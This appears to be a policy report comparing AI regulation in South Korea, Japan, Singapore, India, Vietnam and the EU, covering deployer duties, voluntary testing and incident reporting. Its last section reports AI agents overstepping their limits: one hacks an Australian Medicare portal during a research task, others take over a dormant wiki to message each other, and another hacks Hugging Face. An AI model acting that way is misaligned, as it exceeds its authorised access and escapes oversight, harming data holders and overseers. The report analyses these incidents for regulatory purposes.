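| High-impact AI | Systems in listed areas that could greatly affect life, safety or basic rights | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, supervise the system and keep records |
| High-performance AI | Models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, use cutting-edge technology and could have wide and serious effects | Find, assess and reduce risks, and report to the government, including on safety incidents |

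Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would normally be subject to the EU's heavier duties but not Korea's. In January the Korean government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met all three conditions, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

Most companies will encounter the transparency rules first. They can give the advance notice in their terms of service or on the screen. They may use a hidden label for ordinary generated content if they also tell people once in text or speech. Deepfakes must carry a label that people can recognise. The law firm Shin & Kim lists two exceptions to these rules, for AI whose use is obvious and for AI that an operator uses only internally.

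### How a company finds out whether its system is high-impact

CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation of the Act's opening articles, lists ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations
- decisions that greatly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending
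- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils up to secondary school

The government can add areas by decree but chose not to. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min takes this as a sign that the government wanted to regulate as little as the Act allowed.

Operators must check for themselves before launch. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, explains the test with hiring tools:

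1. The company looks at what the AI does, not at the industry the company belongs to. A maker of car parts enters the hiring area if it uses AI to select applicants.
2. It judges how seriously the AI could affect people, how often, and how far a person really intervenes. A tool that corrects spelling in CVs would pass as harmless. A tool that scores and ranks applicants probably would not, because it effectively decides who is rejected.
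3. It writes down its reasons, even if it concludes that the system is not high-impact. If it can't decide, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from November 2025, describes a draft that would give the ministry 30 days to answer and allow one 30-day extension. Andrew Eichen, who analysed the final decree and guidelines for the IAPP, writes that the answer is only administrative guidance and doesn't bind the courts.

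Whether South Korea classes an AI system as high-impact depends heavily on human review. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that the ministry excludes systems where humans intervene in the final decision. Eichen reads the guidelines as stricter, because the reviewer must have proper authority and examine the substance of the output. Jie reports that in January the government said no service in Korea was high-impact yet. Since the category includes hiring and lending, that is hard to believe unless a person really makes the decision every time.

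Suppose a recruiter reviews the results of the CV tool in the earlier example and reverses 3 of its 1,660 rejections. The operator could cite the recruiter's signature to argue that its tool is not high-impact. Lee Keun-woo warns that a screen with only an approval button may instead prove that the review was a formality. Records of how often reviewers overrule the tool, and how long they spend on each CV, would help show whether it was.

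### What the operators must do

Korea splits the high-impact duties between developers and AI-using operators according to what each can control. The main parts, as Eichen describes them, are these:

| | Developer | AI-using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify risks from the design, data and training | Identify risks in the setting where people use the system, and update them from incidents and complaints |
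| Explanations | Document how the system works and where its limits are | Set up a procedure for explaining results to users |
| Protection of users | Test the system in varied scenarios and build in an emergency stop | Test it in its real setting, take complaints, send feedback to the developer and arrange redress |
| Supervision | Design the points at which a person should step in | Make sure staff can pause or override the system |
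| Records | Document these measures and keep the documents for five years | The same |

Both must also publish the main points of their plans, without trade secrets, and name the person who supervises the system.

On paper, South Korea's requirements for operators are better for measuring outcomes than the EU's rules for deployers. They call for tests in the real setting and feedback to the developer, whereas the AI Act says only that deployers "may" provide data. But the detail comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding. The ministry put out a formal notice on these duties for comment in March but still hadn't adopted it by late October, according to Park Dong-hae (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*. Developers need only make an effort to give operators the information they need.

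An operator may also comply by adopting the measures the developer has already taken on risks, explanations and user protection, provided the operator hasn't materially changed the system. Min objects that this frees the vast majority of businesses that use AI without building it from these duties. Eichen reads the rule more narrowly and says the operator must still adapt the measures to its own setting and remains responsible for supervision and records. Eichen's reading is safer because Min was writing about the first draft of the decree.

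The Act also requires operators to try to assess how a high-impact system affects fundamental rights, but doesn't require them to complete an assessment. To encourage assessments, it directs public agencies to give priority to products that have been through one. One example in the ministry's release is an assessment that identifies sex discrimination against job seekers. Like the EU's version, it would be a forecast.

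### Does an employer or a hospital owe anything?

A company that buys an AI system and only uses it probably has no duties under the Act. The Act defines users as those who receive AI products or services, and places no duties on them. Translations can obscure this. Shin & Kim call AI-using operators "deployers", but most organisations that count as deployers in the EU would be users in Korea.

An employer that buys a CV-screening tool offers applicants jobs rather than AI, so the Act's duties would stay with the tool's vendor. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, writes that internal use does not by itself make a company an AI-using operator, but his example is staff summarising documents, which is very different from rejecting applicants. Lee Keun-woo, who works at the same law firm, assumes in his example of a car-parts maker that an employer does have to check its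 hiring tool. The Act's wording favours the employer, because the duty to check applies before an operator "provides" AI or a product that uses it.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital that buys software to look for tumours. The hospital provides medical care. The software's maker must comply with the law on medical devices, and doing so counts as compliance with the AI Basic Act. But if the hospital put a symptom-checking chatbot on its website, it would become an operator because it would be offering patients an AI service.

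Companies that build AI for their own use might argue that they fall outside South Korea's AI Basic Act. At a seminar on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that develops a system to decide on loans (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The bank could argue that it is neither a developer nor an AI-using operator because it provides customers with loans, not AI. It might then not have to tell applicants that it uses AI, and they could hardly challenge its use without knowing about it. Kang did not claim that the law exempts the bank, but wanted legislators to rule out that interpretation.

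The Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, wants the law to treat in-house AI more lightly than AI for customers, but Park reports that the federation makes an exception for high-impact systems. Legislators could therefore satisfy both the federation and Kang by exempting a tool that summarises meetings while still covering one that decides on loans.

Article 3 of the Act sets out the principle that people significantly affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation. But if the employer is only a user, it's unclear who would have to explain a rejection. Applicants may be better protected by the Personal Information Protection Act, which gives people rights over fully automated decisions. Min expects any serious oversight of AI in Korea to come from that law.

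### What the grace period suspends

The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The law firm Cooley lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea where a foreign company needs one, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A company that neglects its high-impact duties therefore receives an order first and pays a fine only if it ignores the order. The EU's maximum fine for the hiring-software company in the earlier example, which has a turnover of €100 million, is €3 million, more than 170 times the Korean maximum.

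The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Its November 2025 release mentioned only fines, but Digital Today reported that by 21 January the grace period also covered investigations. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US government's International Trade Administration, also describes both as generally deferred, except after serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

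Shin & Kim include corrective orders in the suspension, while Eichen writes that the ministry can still issue them. The official table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) helps to reconcile the two accounts. It shows that Article 40, which covers investigations, remains in the amended Act, and Shin & Kim locate the power to issue corrective orders in the same article. The ministry therefore still has both powers, but its policy is to hold back from using them. An order usually needs an investigation to support it, so a company whose tool quietly rejects women faces little risk of enforcement before 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

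The operators' duties have nonetheless applied since January 2026. The ministry aims to publish the revised test for high-impact AI in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest (Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026)), so companies may not learn it until after the grace period ends. Officials said at the start that they might extend the grace period, and an extension now looks fairly likely.

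### Pressure to change the Act

Companies are still unsure what the Act requires. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact (Cho 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that people could reasonably disagree about what a "significant impact" is. Sun wants binding law, rather than a ministry notice, to define the term.

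Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes most of them, including these:

| Lead sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Operators set limits in advance on what AI agents may do |
| Kim Woo-young | No label where AI only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction |
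| Chae Hyun-il | Public bodies carry out a security review before using AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Developers add machine-readable labels, and service companies add visible ones |
| Jeon Jong-deok | High-impact AI includes systems that strongly influence job placement, task allocation or personnel management |
| Kim Sung-won | The state designates and manages models that endanger national security or public safety |

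Jeon's bill would help workers the most, because it would cover what happens to them after hiring. But they would benefit little if their employers remained users with no duties.

The amendments that have passed mostly promote AI. Those in force since July encourage public bodies to adopt it, and an amendment reported in October concerns access to training data (Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026)).

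On 6 November, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee told ministries to revise existing laws before writing new ones. Legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee wants to make the rules for companies clearer rather than add duties. It allows exceptions for defence, for urgent industrial needs such as data centres, and for misuse that threatens people's lives or basic rights when existing law can't deal with it.

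This is a sensible way to avoid dozens of overlapping laws, but it could leave the gap for employers open, since any amendment to close it would create a duty for companies that have none now. At the November seminar, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said the Act has too little detail on how victims obtain redress or how developers and operators share responsibility. Jung wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct what an AI agent did, but wanted the government to study the costs and benefits of any new rule first.

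### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 2025. It has no high-risk category and no fines. Article 7 applies to any business that uses AI in its work, so it covers the employer and the hospital that Korea's Act probably leaves out. It requires these businesses to cooperate with the government's AI policies and to try to use AI actively to become more efficient. The Act doesn't specify what cooperation involves.

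Article 16 comes closest to an enforcement power. The government is to analyse cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and then give businesses guidance, advice and information or take other necessary measures. It can publish its findings, and could put pressure on a company by naming it. The article doesn't allow the government to fine a company or force it to hand over records.

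In October 2025, the Japanese government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after users of its video generator Sora 2 made clips of well-known anime characters. Masaaki Taira, then the digital minister, hoped that OpenAI would act voluntarily and suggested that the government could use the new Act if it did not. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, said the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved. X restricted the feature that month, but several other governments were also pressing the company, so Japan's request may have made little difference.

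These were requests and warnings, not penalties. It isn't clear that either was a formal use of Article 16, but this makes little difference, because the article would not have compelled the companies to comply.

Most of Japan's practical guidance is in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024. The guidelines divide companies into developers, providers and business users. They say business users should keep to the provider's intended uses, watch for bias in the data they enter and explain their use of AI to the people concerned. An employer that has bought a CV-screening tool therefore gets more direct guidance in Japan than it does from Korea's Act, although it isn't required to follow the Japanese guidelines.

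### What a legal duty adds when fines are small

A Korean vendor that breaks the high-impact rules could lose far more from an order to suspend its main product than from a fine. If following the rules cost it 100 million won a year, a single annual fine of 30 million won would not by itself deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The vendor must also keep five years of records that the ministry can demand, and customers can refuse to buy from a vendor that hasn't published its plans. Japan has no equivalent. Its officials can ask a company for evidence, but the AI Promotion Act doesn't require the company to have kept any.

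The Federation of Korean Industries wants to replace public disclosure with a duty on developers to give their information to the companies that use their AI. The duty is a good idea, because those companies can't manage risks that nobody tells them about. But it doesn't need to replace public disclosure, since the Act already lets companies withhold trade secrets.

The best argument for light rules is that governments don't yet know which duties work. They can revise guidelines in months, while a bad statute may last for years. Small companies also find compliance harder. Seungmin Helen Lee cites a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI startups in which 98% did not feel ready for the Act. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that broad definitions and blunt triggers could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation. Korea's experience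 partly supports this, since companies are still asking which systems the Act covers nearly a year after it took effect.

Lee wants South Korea to phase in enforcement and raise its penalties, because a fine of 30 million won means little to most medium-sized and large companies. Min's objection that a rule without consequences is largely symbolic applies even more to Japan. Public pressure can work on a famous company when the harm is visible, as it was with the anime clips and the Grok images. It works badly on an employer whose tool shortlists women at 70% of the rate for men, because officials don't know which employer to advise.

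Higher fines alone would not help those women in Korea, because the employer is probably a user and so has no duty that it could breach.

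## How do Singapore, India and Vietnam oversee AI in use?

Singapore, like Japan, relies mostly on voluntary guidance, but its government also gives companies free software for testing their AI. India is applying existing laws to AI for now. Vietnam has passed an AI law that resembles the EU's and, unlike South Korea's, clearly gives duties to organisations that only use AI. Taiwan passed a basic act on AI in December 2025 that sets principles for government policy rather than penalties for companies.

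### Singapore's testing tools

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's technology and media regulator, released the first version of AI Verify in 2022. AI Verify combines a checklist with testing software. The checklist covers 11 principles, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight, and a company answers it with documents, for example a record of who can override the system. The software tests how robust a model is, how far its results can be explained, and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The company runs both parts itself, with no pass mark to meet, and gets a report that it can keep private or show to customers.

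In the hiring example, the software could have shown that, among applicants whom recruiters had shortlisted, the tool wrongly rejected 15% of men (30 of 200) and 30% of women (60 of 200). But the company chooses the data and may use only test CVs rather than records of real applicants.

AI Verify was designed for systems that classify or predict. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, tests large language models and applications built on them. It sends a chatbot sets of questions and scores the answers, and helps testers attack the chatbot with prompts meant to make it misbehave. IMDA then drafted a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines for testing such applications. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, runs these projects. Its *What's next?* lists four risks that the draft covered: hallucination (made-up answers), undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack.

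### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with outside testers. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist firms, based in Singapore and eight other places. The deployers came from ten industries, including finance, healthcare and human resources, according to TechNode Global.

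The testers examined whole applications rather than only the models they run on. The foundation chose this approach partly because the acceptable error rate depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service. An application can also fail in more places than a model can, because a company has to connect the model to its own data and systems. The bank's mortgage chatbot could run on an excellent model and still give wrong answers if someone had connected it to last year's terms. Singapore tests models too, and its AI safety institute helped lead a joint exercise with American and British institutes in November 2024.

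This made testing more realistic but also harder. Participants rarely had suitable test data and had to create it. Testers who looked only at the final answer could miss a fault in an earlier step, such as retrieving the wrong document. Some testers used a second language model to grade answers, which is quick but needs checking against human graders. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, IMDA and the foundation concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

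The pilot ended in May 2025, and that July IMDA turned it into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

### Does voluntary testing change what deployers do?

The published take-up figures don't show how many deployers fixed a fault, withdrew a product or tested again after an update. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* counts more than 100 participants, over 33 companies and hundreds of hours of work. The companies are essentially the 17 deployers and 16 testers, so only about half of them had their AI tested. The deployers also volunteered, so they were probably already more careful than most.

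Even if records showed that chatbots improved after testing, IMDA would need to compare them with untested chatbots to tell how much of the improvement was due to testing. Suppose that the tested chatbots gave wrong answers 8% of the time before the pilot and 5% six months later. If similar untested chatbots improved from 8% to 6% over the same period, perhaps because their developers had released better models, testing would account for only one of the three percentage points. IMDA could measure this fairly cheaply by choosing companies by lottery whenever more apply to the sandbox than it can match with testers, and later comparing the error rates of those chosen and those not chosen.

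The British recruitment audits offer some indirect evidence, since the audited companies accepted nearly all the recommendations. But their auditor was a regulator that could have investigated and fined them, while a Singaporean deployer faces no similar risk if it ignores its tester's advice.

Outside assessors may also lack independence, because those who hope to be hired again have some reason to be lenient. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, defines AI assurance as assessing whether a system is trustworthy and telling others the result. It notes that outside assessors typically work under contract to the organisation they assess.

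None of this makes the pilot a failure, because its purpose was to learn how to test applications, and somebody had to do that before any government could sensibly require testing. But the pilot isn't evidence that voluntary testing works as oversight.

### Agents

In January 2026 IMDA published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It asks organisations to do four things:

- assess the risks in advance and limit what the agent can reach, such as which tools and data
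- make named people accountable, and require human approval before important or irreversible actions
- test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it in use
- tell users what the agent can do, and train them to supervise it

The second is the hardest to carry out, because people who approve hundreds of agent actions a day tend to stop reading them. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has warned that autonomous agents can malfunction and weaken human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*.

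Financial firms have tested a more automatic approach in payments, wealth management and client advice. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published with industry in July. The white paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record each action before an AI agent carries it out, to keep the agent within its mandate and risk limits. The records could help measure outcomes, though an agent could stay within its mandate and still steer customers towards poor investments.

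### What Singapore expects of its banks

MAS goes further than IMDA. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering every kind of AI. Breaching them is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, which gives banks a reason to follow them.

Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks, with clear lines of responsibility, and firms must manage those risks throughout a system's life. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them. A Singaporean bank would therefore be accountable for its mortgage chatbot even if a software company built it.

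Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that financial firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk management systems, and Sections 5 and 6 cover controls over the AI life cycle and the firm's own capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

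The later part matters more for outcomes because it covers the controls most likely to reveal that a system treats some customers badly. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that the life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft included fairness, human oversight, testing and monitoring. The draft proposed a single transition period of 12 months, but firms got twice as long for these controls. They also have earlier work to build on. MAS reviewed the use of AI at major banks in 2024, and in March 2026 it published a risk management toolkit written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. It plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents.

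Employers outside finance have no AI supervisor of this kind. Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, passed in 2025 and expected to take effect at the end of 2027, will prohibit all but small employers from discriminating in hiring, whether or not they use AI.

### India's reliance on existing law

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The guidelines advise against a separate AI law for now, arguing that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the risks. They recommend filling gaps with targeted amendments and asking companies to make voluntary commitments, publish transparency reports and handle complaints. They also propose a governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise it and, in the medium term,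 a national database of AI incidents.

Existing law does cover the hiring tool. The Code on Wages, in force since 21 November 2025, bars employers from discriminating by sex when they recruit for the same or similar work, and this applies whether a recruiter or a program rejected the woman. As in Britain, though, she would have to discover the pattern first, and the guidelines don't require anyone to look for it.

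India's data protection law will add a little oversight of AI. The government published detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties. Organisations that it designates as handling especially large amounts of data, or especially sensitive data, must check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. India has no general equivalent of the European right to contest a fully automated decision.

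The clearest new duties since the guidelines concern deepfakes. Amended rules in force since 20 February 2026 require online platforms to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official or court order. The amendments support the government's argument that it can change old rules quickly when it sees a problem, although some problems, such as biased shortlists, are much harder to see than deepfakes.

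The same month, India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi. Digital Watch's account of a discussion on assurance mentions early commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve evaluations in more languages and for particular uses. Testing in more languages would matter a good deal in India, where a chatbot that works well in English may fail in a regional language. Usage data is a start on measuring outcomes, but it comes from developers and describes what people ask a model to do. It wouldn't show, for example, whether a farmer who followed a chatbot's advice had a better harvest.

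### Vietnam's risk classes

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. In the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law defines a deployer much as the EU does. It also defines affected persons, including people a system affects only indirectly.

The provider puts its system in one of three classes before release:

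| Class | Meaning | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Could significantly harm life, health, rights, or public or national interests | Periodic, and when there are signs of a violation |
| Medium risk | Could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI | Reports, random samples or independent assessments |
| Low risk | Everything else | Only after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

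High-risk AI systems in Vietnam need a conformity assessment before use. The prime minister's list of these systems took effect on 15 August. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 entries, 31 of them in transport. The rest cover ethnic and religious affairs, education, healthcare, banking and the courts.

Employment is not among the six sectors, so a tool that ranks CVs is probably not high-risk in Vietnam, though it would be in the EU. A lending system is on the list only if it decides on credit without a credit officer's independent approval. As in South Korea, human review can keep a system out of the strictest category, though requiring the approval to be independent should limit this if inspectors enforce it.

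### What Vietnamese deployers must do

Deployers normally inherit the provider's classification. If they change a system in a way that creates new or higher risks, they must work with the provider to classify it again. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use and monitor the system within its declared purpose and risk level
- protect data and make sure that people can intervene
- report serious incidents
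- explain to the authorities how it runs the system and controls the risks
- give users and affected people general information about how the system works
- cooperate with the provider and the authorities on inspections and monitoring after release

The last duty is firmer than its European counterpart, but the law doesn't specify what data deployers should send to the provider. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a government decree in force since 1 May also requires deployers to monitor the system's performance. As in the EU, this monitoring doesn't have to cover outcomes such as who gets a loan.

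The employer with the CV tool would have much less to do. Deployers of low-risk systems must account for their use only if an authority asks, which it may do only when there are signs that somebody has broken the law or affected people's rights. But once an inspection begins, Vietnamese officials can demand technical files, system logs and training data, and they must publish their conclusions. They could calculate the selection ratio from this material if the employer had recorded applicants' sex.

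Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must notify Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal. The portal opened only on 28 August 2026, almost six months after the law took effect, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). In June, Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that the government had announced no formal alternative to the portal. Providers declare the information themselves, and the portal issues an identification code automatically. Unlike a Chinese filing number, the code doesn't mean that an official has reviewed anything.

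### When old systems must comply

Vietnam, unlike the EU, gives all existing systems a deadline.

| When the system went into use | Healthcare, education and finance | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2026, whatever its risk class | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Before 15 August 2026, if on the high-risk list | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| In the six months after 15 August 2026, if on the list | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |

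As a result, a bank that started using an automated lending system on 14 August has until September 2027 to comply, while a competitor that started just two days later must comply six months sooner. In the meantime, the authorities can suspend an existing system they consider a serious danger.

Public agencies must also write an impact assessment, and publish it without secrets or personal data, if they operate a high-risk system or one that significantly affects human rights, social equality or public interests. The second category could include a CV tool that is not on the high-risk list, but only if a ministry rather than a private company uses it. Like the EU's version, the assessment must describe the risks, the controls and how people can intervene, but it need not cover what happens to applicants afterwards.

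## When an AI system causes harm, who must report it, to whom and how fast?

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the Australian government heard about it only in September. Incident reporting rules are meant to prevent such delays. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. Vietnam has since begun requiring them for AI systems in general. The UK, Japan, Singapore and India rely mostly on older rules about medical devices, personal data and cyberattacks.

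### What happened to the Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into the Medicare portal and took public and non-public data.

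OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

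The email came 83 days after the breach. Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 days, so no reporting deadline could have helped during that time. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before Australia did. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

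### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" causes any of several harms, ranging from death to a breach of fundamental-rights duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague. For example, the Act sets no threshold for serious property damage.

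The word "indirectly" greatly widens the duty to report. The European Commission's draft guidance of 26 September 2025 gives the example of software that misreads a patient's results and causes harm only after a doctor acts on them. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission would treat this as reportable, along with a loan refused because of a flawed AI assessment and a selection procedure that discriminates against qualified applicants. A narrower reading would be hard to defend, because most high-risk systems advise people who then act. If a doctor's approval removed the duty to report, regulators would hear about hardly any misdiagnoses by software.

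The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, so even the draft was late. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December. The reporting duty in Article 73 probably doesn't bind anyone yet.

### How fast a provider must report

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than a deadline that depends on the harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report separately, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out their deadlines.

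| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
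| Later reports | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Every 4 weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident |

Suppose a French employer calculates on 1 March 2028 that its new hiring tool shortlists women at 70% of the rate for men, and tells the provider the same day. If this is a serious incident, the provider must report it by 16 March at the latest. If it is still investigating, it can send an incomplete report first.

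The deadline could be much shorter if the tool did the same thing in other member states. A widespread infringement includes the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once, if it harms people's collective interests. A discriminatory shortlist in France, Spain and Poland might therefore have to be reported within two days, while the limit for a death is ten. One justification is that authorities in several countries need an early warning to act together.

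The provider could still avoid reporting, though. A ratio of 0.70 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, and Article 73 doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that an employer has broken discrimination law. Its "reasonable likelihood" standard concerns whether the system caused the incident. A cautious provider would report anyway, but a less cautious one could wait, suggesting that the ratio reflects men and women applying for different vacancies. The 15-day period also doesn't start if the employer never calculates the ratio.

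After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes, such as by retraining the hiring tool. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the bodies that protect them. For an equality body, this notice could be the first sign that a particular tool deserves attention.

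Providers report some AI incidents under laws other than the AI Act. If a medical device contains AI, its manufacturer reports deaths and injuries under device law, and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the Act. The same applies to providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as those for critical infrastructure under EU cybersecurity law. This avoids duplicate reports, but it also means the AI Act's reports alone won't give a full count of AI incidents in Europe.

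### When a deployer can't reach the provider

Deployers normally report a serious incident to the provider first. If a deployer can't reach the provider, Article 26 of the Act applies Article 73 to the deployer, with the necessary changes. In practice, the deployer then files the report the provider would have filed, under the same deadlines.

A lender might find that its credit-scoring system has been rejecting applicants with foreign-sounding names, after the system's provider has gone bankrupt. The lender can describe the harm fairly well from its own records of who applied and who was refused, but it can't open the model to find the cause. The Act doesn't fix how long a deployer must keep trying to reach a provider, but the time limits for reporting can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the harm, so a lender that waits ten days for a reply may have only five left to report.

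Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists accountability for providers "and, to a degree, users" among the purposes of the reporting rules. That qualifier is about right, because the deployer's main duty is to pass on information about incidents. This duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### Reports about general-purpose models

For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice, and the Commission published a matching reporting template in November 2025.

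Developers have already used this channel, and two cases show that its reporting threshold is unclear. In 2026, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI filed a report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Commission wouldn't reveal when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was late. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

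Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report its models' hack of Hugging Face, which was disclosed in July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful that OpenAI had to report the hack, because it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and caused no serious harm to property. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but these aren't binding.

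Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's website, points out that a report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing. He also notes that the Code treats "near misses", a term that isn't in the Act, as a reason for developers to reassess their risks. Developers don't have to report each near miss.

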